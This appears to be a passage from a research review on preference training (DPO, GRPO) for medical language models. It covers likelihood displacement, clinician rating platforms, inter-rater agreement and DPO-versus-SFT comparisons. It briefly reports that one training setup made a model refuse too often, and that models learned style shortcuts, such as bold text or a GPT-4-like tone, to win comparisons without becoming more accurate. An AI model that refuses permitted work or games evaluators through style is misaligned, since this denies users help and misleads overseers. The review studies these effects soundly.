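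Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. They trained it on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

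They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Training that lowers the probability of the rejected answer then also lowers the probability of the preferred one. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

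This is a problem for medical data because two plans that differ only in dose make the clinician's reason unusually clear, but may also be the kind of pair that displaces probability. Shared wording alone is a poor guide to which pairs are harmful. Only a measure computed from the model's internal representations identified them reliably, so a team would have to check its pairs against its own model.

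Similarity between pairs can also matter. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but it also made answers with related meanings more likely. The paper suggests that this spillover across many pairs could make preferred answers less likely. This doesn't contradict the "No" and "Never" result, which came from many steps on one prompt. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found a lower average likelihood for preferred answers on test data, so the fall is not confined to the training pairs.

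Later work has measured the damage and tried to repair it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compared several losses on Pythia-410M, a very small model, using general conversations. The table gives changes from the SFT model, in nats.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift (weakens the push on all rejected answers) | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
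| IPO (aims for a fixed gap) | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO (ties scores to fixed targets) | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO (weakens the push on answers that are already unlikely) | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A fall of 11.90 nats makes the preferred answers roughly 150,000 times less likely, yet standard DPO has one of the widest gaps in the table. Most of the lost probability went to outputs the model already favoured. The three methods that best protected the preferred answers all had narrower gaps, so a wide gap does not show that training is going well. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports another modified loss that reduces displacement and stays competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. None of these experiments used clinical answers.

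Even when training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, the model may still write the rejected one more often. If it initially writes the rejected answer 1,000 times as often as the preferred one, a relative shift of 5 nats towards the preferred answer leaves the rejected answer almost seven times as likely. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that patients would get better answers. A team can track the probability of preferred answers on held-out cases, but it also needs clinicians to read what the trained model writes.

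### Pairs from the model and pairs from elsewhere

Preference pairs are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the answers, and off-policy if the answers came from another model, a doctor or an existing dataset. On-policy pairs concern mistakes that the model makes. If the model never recommends 50 mg of morphine, training it on a pair that rejects that dose corrects little.

A preferred answer from another source may also be one that the model would almost never write. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO learns very little from such answers. For example, suppose training raises the probability of a specialist's answer from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, a gain of 23 nats in log-probability. With β = 0.1 and no change in the rejected answer's probability, the loss drops to 0.095 and the pair's weight in the gradient falls to less than a fifth of its initial value. Further training on the pair therefore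 has less effect, although the model still has almost no chance of producing the preferred answer.

Training a model on text it would be unlikely to write can also have side effects. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources of preferred answers for training a model to refuse unsafe requests. Refusals written by people were improbable under the SFT model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Refusals that the SFT model wrote itself, after an instruction to refuse, avoided both problems. A specialist's polished answer could cause the same problems if it reads nothing like the model's own writing, though this test covered only refusals.

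On-policy pairs go out of date as the weights change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst are paired for the DPO loss before the cycle repeats. This brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid, because no clinician can judge new answers at every step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise in which the model generates one batch before training, and this is mixed with existing pairs.

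Off-policy answers are still useful because they can contain knowledge missing from all of the model's drafts, and DPO can train on them regardless of who wrote them. Wang and colleagues combined model-written clinical notes with physicians' edits. Their model wrote three versions of each note, and physicians picked the best and the worst, then made small corrections to the best. The preferred note was still mostly the model's own writing, but the corrections could fix facts that the model had got wrong. The team collected new choices before a second round of training.

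### How GRPO uses scores instead of pairs

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is always close to on-policy, because the model generates new answers throughout training. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, gives each a reward and compares that reward with the group's average. It then makes tokens in above-average answers more likely and tokens in below-average answers less likely. The group average replaces the extra model that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. A cap on the size of each step and a KL penalty limit how much the model changes.

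Liu and colleagues sampled five answers per infertility case. Each answer could earn a reward of 0.3 for the right assisted-reproduction method, 0.3 for the right ovarian-stimulation regimen, 0.2 for the right type of infertility, and up to 0.2 for the starting dose of the stimulating hormone. A dose within 25 international units of the one in the patient's record earned the full 0.2, a dose within 50 earned 0.1, and any other dose earned nothing.

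Suppose five answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.7, so GRPO reinforces the first two answers, leaves the third alone and suppresses the last two, with the strongest effect on the first and last. Many versions also divide each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards. If all five answers earn the same reward, the rewards don't contribute to the update.

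Unlike a preference pair, this reward can penalize a large dose error more than a small one. But GRPO needs a score for every new answer, which clinicians cannot supply by hand. In the infertility study, the scores came from treatment decisions in patients' records, not directly from clinicians' preferences. A reward model fitted to clinicians' choices between answers could supply the scores instead.

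### Turning ratings, corrections and edits into training data

Developers can build preference pairs from clinicians' ratings. If a clinician rates one answer 4 out of 5 and another 2, a developer can label the first as preferred. This loses the size of the difference, so ratings of 5 and 1 produce the same label as ratings of 4 and 3. Training a reward model to predict the ratings themselves would preserve that difference.

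In *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (2024), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had at least three annotators score parts of online consultations from 0 to 2 on rules such as whether the doctor had reached a goal in the right order. They trained a second model to predict these scores, then combined the scores in a weighted sum, in which a goal counted for little if the doctor had skipped an earlier one. The higher-scoring of two possible replies became the preferred answer for DPO.

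Corrections are attractive because clinicians already edit drafts as part of their work. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to use an edit:

- The edited text can be a reference answer for SFT.
- The edited and original texts can form a preference pair.
- The amount of editing can be a cost for reinforcement learning to reduce.

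One analysis found that the best option depends on the users, the data and the model. Combining all three did better than any one alone in two test domains.

Edits also contain things that a model should not learn. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (*Actionable Feedback*, 2026) examined 30,000 visits for which an AI tool had drafted part of the notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes included something the tool could not have known, such as details from an unrecorded conversation. As with the doctors' summaries for patients, a model trained on such notes can learn to add details it has no evidence for.

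To test this, the team simulated edits to hospital summaries, using summaries by real clinicians as a guide, and fine-tuned three small open models on them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, overlap with the medical terms in clinicians' summaries rose from 0.253 to 0.380, but accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the team first undid edits that the patient's notes did not support, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

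Nurse practitioners reviewed summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as good as the original model's in nine. The sample was small, and the edits were simulated. The experiment also used SFT rather than DPO, but DPO would probably have the same problem, because the answer labeled better in each pair would contain the unsupported detail.

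Developers can also create pairs artificially. For the patient-message drafts, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* used a language model to add useful content to one copy of a reply and remove it from another. The earlier *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) paired reference summaries with versions containing invented facts. Such pairs make the intended difference explicit, but their designers decide in advance what counts as better.

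### What one choice leaves out

A clinician choosing between two drafts may weigh accuracy, missing warnings, clarity and what the ward can provide. The preference pair records which draft the clinician chose, but not why, whether the margin was narrow, whether both drafts were dangerous, or whether the rejected draft had a better paragraph on follow-up. DPO makes such a paragraph less likely along with the rest of the rejected draft.

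Training can also reinforce traits that the preferred answers share but weren't chosen for. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), an automatic checker chose the more factual of several answers. Those answers also tended to be shorter, because they left out false statements, and DPO trained the model to write much shorter answers. A medical model trained this way could invent fewer facts but also give fewer warnings.

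Several criteria can even produce choices that no scores can explain. Suppose a clinician prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of these three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

A clinician who always picks the answer that is better on two of three criteria can prefer A to B on safety and clarity, B to C on safety and completeness, and C to A on completeness and clarity. A reward model cannot reproduce all three choices, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

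Pooling preferences from clinicians with different habits may cause a similar problem. Dou and colleagues observed that some doctors collect a full history before suggesting a diagnosis, while others suggest one early and test it with further questions. They suspect that training on both preferences explains why some medical models diagnose too soon and others never stop asking questions. Either habit can be sound, but a preference pair doesn't include which one the clinician was following.

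Separate scores for safety, completeness and clarity would preserve more of the clinician's judgement, but someone must still decide how much each score should count. Liu and colleagues chose their reward weights on clinical grounds and did not train models with other reward weights, so the effect of that choice is unknown.

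## How are clinicians' judgements collected, and how far do clinicians agree?

Most projects show clinicians two model answers to the same question and ask which is better. Some also ask for scores or reasons, which provide some of the information that a choice alone omits. Clinicians who judge the same two answers often disagree, so a hospital that wants to train a model on clinicians' preferences has to decide whose preferences to use.

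### How MOOVE works

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is an online platform where clinicians test medical language models. Hartley, a doctor whose laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL also develops the Meditron models, presented it as a way for doctors to check Meditron. It now covers models from many developers. A judgement takes four steps:

1. A clinician writes a question, often a vignette with a trap in it.
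2. Two models answer. The platform hides their names and shuffles the order.
3. A clinician picks the better answer or calls them equal.
4. The same clinician scores both answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, from −2 to +2.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, give the meaning of each score:

- **+2:** strong performance
- **+1:** generally good, with minor issues
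- **0:** mixed, or adequate only in some contexts
- **−1:** notable issues that could mislead, or a key constraint left out
- **−2:** severe failure, meaning dangerous or materially misleading

A score of zero can mean that an answer is right in one hospital and wrong in another, or that it is mediocre everywhere.

The 2026 snapshot that Elhassan and colleagues analysed contains 26,804 comparisons and more than 376,000 scores, covering 13 models and 76 specialties. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries contributed. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, an earlier analysis by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reported 18,685 comparisons from 736 clinicians, which suggests that most of the added comparisons came from clinicians who were already taking part. The questions have a median length of 46 words, so most contain far less information than a patient's record.

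Each kind of record has a different use in training:

| Record | Possible use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | A prompt for new answers, a pattern for synthetic cases, or a test case | A correct answer |
| Choice | A preference pair for DPO or a reward model | The reason and the margin |
| Scores | A separate reward for each criterion, or a filter that drops pairs whose preferred answer scored −1 or lower | A guarantee that clinicians use the scale alike |

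Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used some of the vignettes as patterns for MeditronFO's synthetic cases and set others aside for testing. Collecting choices and scores from the same person also lets researchers check one against the other. Elhassan and colleagues did this and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

### MedArena and CLEVER

MOOVE's vignettes are test cases, and doctors trying to make a model fail may not ask the questions they ask at work. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let clinicians ask whatever they wanted. Two randomly chosen models answered, and the clinician could prefer either one, call a tie or reject both. By November 2025, 357 users had made 1,571 choices. About a third of the questions were about medical facts of the kind exams test, another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and the rest included diagnosis, paperwork and explanations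 for patients. Users were asked to leave out identifiable patient information, so the site has few complex cases with full records.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether presentation was driving the rankings. They started from the Bradley-Terry model, gave each language model one overall score, and added terms for style:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in bold text + …)

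The weights w show how much each feature affects the choice between models of equal quality. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others, but length had no clear effect once the formula included the other features. Bold text still made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.96 with the originals, although the order of the top models changed.

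The check gives more reason to trust the rankings than to trust MedArena's choices as training data. A ranking averages over many choices, but DPO learns from every pair, so a model trained on these choices could learn to use more bold text.

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025), the company John Snow Labs compared its own medical models with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors wrote 500 new cases that involved summarizing notes, extracting facts from them, and answering research and general medical questions. Reviewers then compared the models' answers on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, without knowing which model wrote each answer. In summarization, they found the company's smaller model more factual in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%.

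The company still influences what counts as good, even when the models' names are hidden. Kocaman acknowledges that training for brevity may explain the company's lead on conciseness, one of the three criteria. The paper describes the reviewers as employees in one place and as external contractors in another.

### How far clinicians agree

Two clinicians who guess at random will sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this:

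kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The intraclass correlation in the last row of the table is a different measure, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from the answers rather than the raters.

| Source | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | Whether an answer matched the exam key | 97.2% |
| Klug and colleagues | Which of two intensive-care answers was better | Kappa 0.30 |
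| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Which of two MOOVE answers was better | Kappa 0.22 |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Which MOOVE answer was safer, on pairs with a unanimous overall verdict | Kappa 0.31 |
| Kocaman | Which of two answers was more factual | Intraclass correlation between −0.10 and 0.14 for a single rater |

Raw agreement rates and kappa values are not directly comparable, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. In the MOOVE data, a clinician's verdict matched the other clinicians' most common verdict on the same pair 58.0% of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement about 39% of the time, so the corresponding kappa is only 0.309.

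The kappa for a given percentage agreement also depends on how often each verdict occurs. Savage and colleagues' models answered between 7% and 40% of the exam questions correctly. At 97.2% agreement, kappa would be 0.94 if both physicians had marked 40% of answers correct, and 0.78 if they had marked 7% correct. Both values are far above the others in the table. However, the physicians only had to decide whether an answer meant the same thing as the exam key, which already gave the correct answer.

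Choosing between free-text answers is harder. Clinicians were unanimous on only 576 of the 1,325 MOOVE pairs that at least two of them reviewed. In the intensive-care study, both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the answers in many pairs may have differed little.

The safety figure needs particular care because it comes only from those 576 pairs. Even clinicians who agreed on the better answer often disagreed on which was safer. On the same pairs, kappa was 0.51 for clinical soundness and 0.62 for fit with the clinical setting. Agreement on safety may be low partly because two answers are often equally safe, and kappa tends to be low when one verdict dominates. Elhassan and colleagues analysed the whole snapshot and found moderate agreement on safety and lower agreement on accuracy. The two analyses cover different answers, so comparing them doesn't show which criterion is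 harder to judge.

Some datasets contain no disagreement because of how they were built. For their triage task, Savage and colleagues had one physician label 2,400 patient messages and excluded those that were ambiguous or needed no reply, leaving 1,800. Such data give a model no training on the messages that staff would disagree about.

### What disagreement can mean

Some disagreement is error. When three doctors in CLEVER judged the same cases again two weeks later, they changed about 17% of their labels. Haste may also contribute. MedArena's users took a median of 55 seconds to judge two answers that typically totalled about 1,300 words. Reading both in full would take around five minutes, so many users must have skimmed.

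Error cannot explain all of the disagreement, though, because the CLEVER doctors were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Their intraclass correlations on the repeat test were between 0.60 and 0.93, far above the figures for agreement between doctors on factuality. Each doctor seems to have applied a fairly stable standard that the others did not share.

Missing information also causes disagreement. If a vignette doesn't mention kidney function, one clinician may assume it is normal and approve a standard dose, while another marks the answer down for not asking about it. Elhassan and colleagues suggest treating wide disagreement as a warning that a question is underspecified, or that a minority of experts have spotted a hazard that the others missed. Klug and colleagues found that answers on which the experts agreed scored higher on every criterion. Disagreement can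 therefore help a team find weak answers to review.

Clinicians also differ in training and resources. A surgeon and a geriatrician may notice different risks in the same plan, and a scan that is routine in Lausanne may be unavailable in a rural clinic. CLEVER's doctors reviewed every task regardless of specialty, and Kocaman attributes many of their "neutral" votes to gaps in expertise. A neurologist who votes neutral on a cancer question may be unable to judge the answers rather than consider them equally good.

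Clinicians can agree on the facts and still weigh values differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will, which favours preventing harm, or discharge them, which favours their autonomy. Kappa across the panel was 0.244. The typical split was about 18 to 7, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes.

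Chandak and colleagues recorded whether each option promoted or violated each of four values: autonomy, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. They then fitted a weight for each value to the physicians' decisions to estimate how much it influenced them. As a group, the physicians gave autonomy more weight than justice or avoiding harm. The individual weights were clearly unequal for 11 of the 25 physicians, but fifty decisions were too few to tell for the other 14.

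The cases were meant to be divisive, so ordinary questions should produce less disagreement of this kind. The analysis also depends on debatable labels. When other physicians relabelled which values each option promoted or violated, pairs of them agreed 59% of the time. Still, the study shows that raters would sometimes disagree even if they were better informed or more careful.

### What a three-to-two vote discards

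Suppose an 84-year-old man has pneumonia and wants to stay at home. Answer A recommends admitting him to hospital, and answer B recommends antibiotics at home and a nurse's visit the next morning. Three clinicians choose A and two choose B. One of the clinicians who chose B works in a town where nurses visit patients every day, and the other gives more weight to what the man wants.

A majority vote records this split as "A preferred", the same label that a unanimous panel would produce. It discards the two votes for B, the fact about home nursing and the concern for the patient's wishes. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all clinicians prefer A, a random panel of five will still favour B about 32% of the time.

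One alternative is to keep the vote shares by entering the pair in the training data five times, three times with A preferred and twice with B preferred. The two opposing votes limit how far DPO widens the gap between the answers. This method needs several clinicians to judge each pair, so the same budget covers fewer questions.

At the low beta values common in DPO, a model trained on data that includes clinicians' disagreements still turns even a narrow majority into near-certain advice. Existing models also vary much less in their recommendations than physicians do. When Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models about each dilemma ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases.

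It isn't clear that a model should match the split, because two identical patients could then get different advice by chance, whatever their own wishes. Chandak and colleagues describe three forms of pluralism: matching a population's vote shares, presenting the range of reasonable answers, and adapting to a perspective that the user states. For the man with pneumonia, presenting both options and asking what matters to him seems better than choosing one at random. If neither A nor B does this, the clinicians need to write a third answer.

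Weighting votes by specialty suits disagreements that come from differences in expertise. If the two clinicians who chose B are geriatricians and their votes count double, B wins by four to three. But someone has to set the weights, and specialists' habits can also influence their votes. Giving specialists extra weight is easier to defend on a question about a drug interaction than on whether an old man should be allowed to stay at home.

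Separate local models are suited to cases where clinicians' judgements differ because their resources differ. CHUV used its own clinicians' judgements to adapt a model for its hospital, and in a talk Hartley offered MOOVE's participants a chatbot adapted to their preferences and specialty. But dividing the data leaves less for training each model. MOOVE's 26,804 comparisons average about 350 per specialty, before any division by country. A local model can also learn local mistakes, and it doesn't resolve disagreements between colleagues on the same ward. Where the difference depends on a fact, such as whether nurses make home visits, adding that fact to the prompt takes less work than training another model.

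A team can also drop disputed pairs. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did this when they tested an AI judge against clinicians, because they needed clear verdicts to compare it with. But dropping disputed pairs from the training data would remove 749 of the 1,325 MOOVE pairs with more than one reviewer, probably including many of the hardest questions.

To choose sensibly among these options, a team needs to know why its clinicians disagreed. It would help to ask them for a short reason whenever they disagree about a pair of responses. MedArena made reasons optional, and users gave one for only 153 of their 1,571 choices.

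### Who is missing from the panel

Doctors make up most of these panels. More than 84% of MedArena users who stated their credentials were physicians, and the rest included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. CLEVER's reviewers were doctors, as were all 25 members of Chandak and colleagues' US-based panel. MOOVE is open only to clinicians, and its raters were unpaid volunteers, so people with spare time or a strong interest in AI are probably overrepresented. Most MedArena users made only a few choices while a small group made many, which gives that group more influence unless the developer limits it.

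Nurses would notice different faults because they can tell whether a ward has the staff to check a patient every hour, or whether discharge instructions will make sense to a tired family. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of OpenEvidence LLM-Generated Responses And Standard Clinical Nurse-Sourced Answers* compares an AI tool's answers with nurses' answers, but general internists rather than nurses judge the results. Carra suggests adding medical librarians, who could check whether an answer summarizes the quality of the evidence accurately.

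When the disagreement is about values, patients are the most important people missing from the panel, because they live with the outcome. They are also the best judges of whether they understand an explanation. In MedArena, clinicians rather than patients chose between answers meant for patients, and 60% of the reasons they gave concerned clarity and presentation. Patients are poorly placed to check a dose of warfarin, so a sensible panel would ask different people different questions. Clinicians could judge whether each option is medically sound, nurses whether the ward can carry it out, and patients whether they understand the choice and can accept its trade-offs.

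## Does preference training beat supervised fine-tuning in direct comparisons?

Preference training after SFT often raises a medical model's scores, but few comparisons show that the preferences caused the gain, because the preference-trained model has usually had more training than the SFT model. None of the medical comparisons below used training pairs that came from clinicians choosing between two drafts, so they are better evidence about the training objective than about expert judgement.

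### DPO after SFT on four kinds of task

Savage and colleagues ran the most direct medical comparison. They trained two open-weight models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B, first by SFT and then by DPO, and tested every version on unseen cases. There were four kinds of task:

- **Classification:** decide whether a passage describes a urinary infection or only white cells in the urine (300 training examples).
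- **Reasoning:** answer open-ended board exam questions about diagnosis and treatment (4,095 examples).
- **Summarization:** condense a discharge note into two or three sentences (4,500 examples).
- **Triage:** decide whether a patient's message is urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it (1,300 examples).

| Task and measure | Model | Base | SFT | DPO after SFT | P value, DPO against SFT |
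|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | .55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >.99 |
| Reasoning (accuracy) | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | .003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | .004 |
| Summarization (1 to 5) | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <.001 |
| Triage, who answers (F1) | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <.001 |
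| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | <.001 |
| Triage, urgency (F1) | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >.99 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Because the team compared the models on five outcomes, it treated only P values below .01 as significant. By that standard, DPO beat SFT in seven of the ten comparisons and never did significantly worse.

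The paper gives two scores for Mistral after SFT on deciding who should answer a message: 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results. The lower score is almost certainly right. In an earlier version, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), Mistral after SFT correctly identified 25% of the messages that needed a physician and 95% of those that didn't. Llama3 after SFT correctly identified 34% and 99%, and its F1 score was 0.58. Mistral did worse on both kinds of message, so it cannot have matched that score on the same messages.

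DPO took two to four times as many GPU-hours as SFT according to the body of the paper, though the abstract gives an upper limit of three. For summarization, 1,000 training steps took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO. Because DPO started from the finished SFT model, a hospital using DPO this way would have to run both stages.

### What the triage scores hide

The rejected answers in the triage task added no new information because there were only two labels to choose from. This limits triage as a test of expert feedback, though it looks like the study's best one because it used a physician's labels.

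A little algebra shows what did change. Suppose the model answers in one word and gives nearly all its probability to the two labels. Let z be the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability divided by the wrong label's, and let z₀ be its value after SFT. The two losses are then:

SFT loss = −ln σ(z)

DPO loss = −ln σ(β(z − z₀))

The SFT and DPO losses both fall as z rises, so they train the model toward the same result. They differ in how heavily they weight each message. SFT gives a message whose correct label has a probability of 0.1 90 times the weight of one at 0.99. DPO starts by weighting every message equally, and at a low β it continues to give a message substantial weight long after the model has the label right. Any gain in triage must therefore come from this different weighting or from the additional training.

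SFT was also a weak baseline here. Training on 1,300 labelled messages did not significantly improve either model on either triage decision, although 300 examples had been enough to raise the urinary infection scores to nearly 1. A better-tuned SFT run might have closed some of the gap.

The F1 scores also don't show which mistakes the models made. The 2024 version of the paper reports sensitivity (the share of physician or urgent messages that the model flagged) and specificity (the share of the other messages that it did not flag). The last column of the table combines them into d′, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. It adds the two percentages after converting each into standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model answers "physician" more often without getting better at separating the groups, d′ should stay about the same.

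| Decision | Model | Sensitivity, SFT → DPO | Specificity, SFT → DPO | F1, SFT → DPO | d′, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a physician | Llama3 | 34% → 80% | 99% → 84% | 0.58 → 0.74 | 1.91 → 1.84 |
| | Mistral | 25% → 64% | 95% → 89% | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 1.59 |
| Urgent | Llama3 | 76% → 63% | 69% → 90% | 0.79 → 0.91 | 1.20 → 1.61 |
| | Mistral | 64% → 76% | 83% → 78% | 0.87 → 0.85 | 1.31 → 1.48 |

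Llama3's large gain from DPO in choosing who should answer may reflect only a lower threshold for choosing "physician". It rarely chose "physician" after SFT and did so much more often after DPO, but it was no better at distinguishing messages that needed a physician from those that didn't. A hospital could get a similar effect from the SFT model by lowering the probability required to send a message to a physician. Mistral's gain on the same decision seems more likely to reflect an improved ability to distinguish the messages. These estimates are rough because d′, the measure of that ability, assumes normally distributed scores, and the test set had only 200 messages.

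For urgency, the changes in F1 score are misleading about patient safety. DPO raised Llama3's score to 0.91, but the model missed 37% of urgent messages, compared with 24% after SFT and 11% before any fine-tuning. At 63% sensitivity, F1 for the urgent messages could not exceed 0.77 even with no false alarms, so the reported score must depend heavily on the non-urgent messages. Mistral's score fell slightly with DPO, but the model caught more urgent messages.

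### Exam answers, GPT-4 summaries and the "word association" hypothesis

The reasoning result is stronger. Each model answered about 30 more of the 410 test questions correctly after DPO than after SFT, as marked by physicians. Each rejected answer also added new information by identifying a plausible option as wrong. That information came from the exam key, so the experiment shows that contrasting correct answers with wrong ones can help, but it doesn't show what a clinician's preference would add.

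The summarization gains, 0.13 and 0.10 on a five-point scale, are harder to interpret because GPT-4 wrote all the preferred summaries and also graded the results. A model could score higher by sounding more like GPT-4, even if its summaries were no more useful to a doctor. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found a similar shortcut in medical models that read images. When supervised reference answers were the preferred answers in each pair, the models used differences in style to get better at ranking the pairs, but they did not become more clinically accurate.

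Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple "word association", which is enough for tasks with clear rules, while DPO teaches more complex patterns by contrasting good and bad answers. No experiment in the study tested this hypothesis. The classification task provides little support for it because SFT had already scored 0.97 or more, which left DPO almost no room to improve.

A fifth task, which appears only in the 2024 version, only partly fits the hypothesis. The models had to explain a low blood sodium level from three laboratory values. The cases were otherwise worded identically, so word association could not solve the task. After SFT, the F1 scores were 0.18 for Llama3 and 0.16 for Mistral. DPO did not reliably solve the task either. Llama3 rose to 0.27, which was not a significant change (P = .79), and Mistral stayed at 0.16.

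*MedLLM* (2026) also gives reason for doubt. In a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters, DPO sharply widened the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy little. The paper concludes that, at this scale, DPO refines distinctions the model can already make rather than adding new knowledge. Llama3 8B is about 80 times larger, so the result may not apply to it.

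### Separating preferences from extra training

Some studies include no SFT model, so they can't show which method works better. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to teach Mistral 7B to rewrite nursing notes about heart failure. GPT generated the preferred notes and experts verified them, while the rejected notes were Mistral's drafts or the original notes. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference texts, rose from 0.173 to 0.318, and experts rated the notes as more accurate and complete. But the baseline was Mistral before any fine-tuning, and SFT on the 7,070 preferred notes might have produced much of the improvement.

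A study that compares DPO with SFT also needs a model trained with SFT for longer, because the extra SFT could produce the same gain as DPO. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to solve logic problems with steps that a program can check. DPO made all three sizes of model more reliable than SFT did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the paper also reports the result of continuing SFT, which did about as well as DPO and was slightly ahead on all four measures.

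The closest medical equivalent is *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took two models that read medical images and selected 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data. They used the same instructions for a further round of SFT and to build preference pairs for nine kinds of DPO. On questions about images, SFT raised accuracy by 2.3 points in one model and 2.8 in the other. Of the 18 DPO models, seven beat SFT, one tied with it and ten did worse. The researchers concluded that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from additional training.

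DPO did better on free text. Two experts examined 40 image captions and 40 radiology reports from each of four versions of one model. They found severe misreadings of the image in 85% of the SFT version's captions, compared with 50% for a DPO version trained to reject answers in which GPT-4o had inserted errors. For radiology reports, the figures were 77.5% and 57.5%. But many of the severe errors had become minor ones, and only 20% of the DPO version's captions were free of misreadings. The samples are small, but they show a benefit that did not appear in the accuracy scores on image questions.

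Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs around the errors they had seen. They used GPT-4o to change one detail in a correct answer, such as "right" to "left", while keeping the length and tone the same. DPO on 10,000 of these pairs reached 45.5% accuracy, compared with 41.0% for SFT and 42.0% for the best of the earlier DPO versions. The design of the pairs mattered more than the choice among existing DPO methods. However, the gain over SFT can't be attributed to DPO alone, because no SFT model was trained on examples selected for the same errors.

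DPO had a much larger advantage when the model wrote both answers itself. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write eight summaries of part of a hospital stay. An automatic checker compared each claim with the patient's record. They then paired a summary that had few contradicted claims with one that had several. Both had to contain a similar number of checkable claims, so that DPO would not simply teach the model to say less. SFT used only the preferred summaries from the 1,513 pairs.

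On the development cases, the checker flagged 10.4% of the original model's claims as contradicting the record, compared with 11.8% after SFT and 1.6% after DPO. These figures overstate DPO's advantage because the team used the same checker and cases to choose which DPO version to keep. On new patients, the rate fell from 10.7% with the original model to 1.9% with DPO when measured by the checker, but from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o. Two researchers who compared summaries without knowing their source also preferred DPO's for accuracy, by 56 to 18, but only against the original model's.

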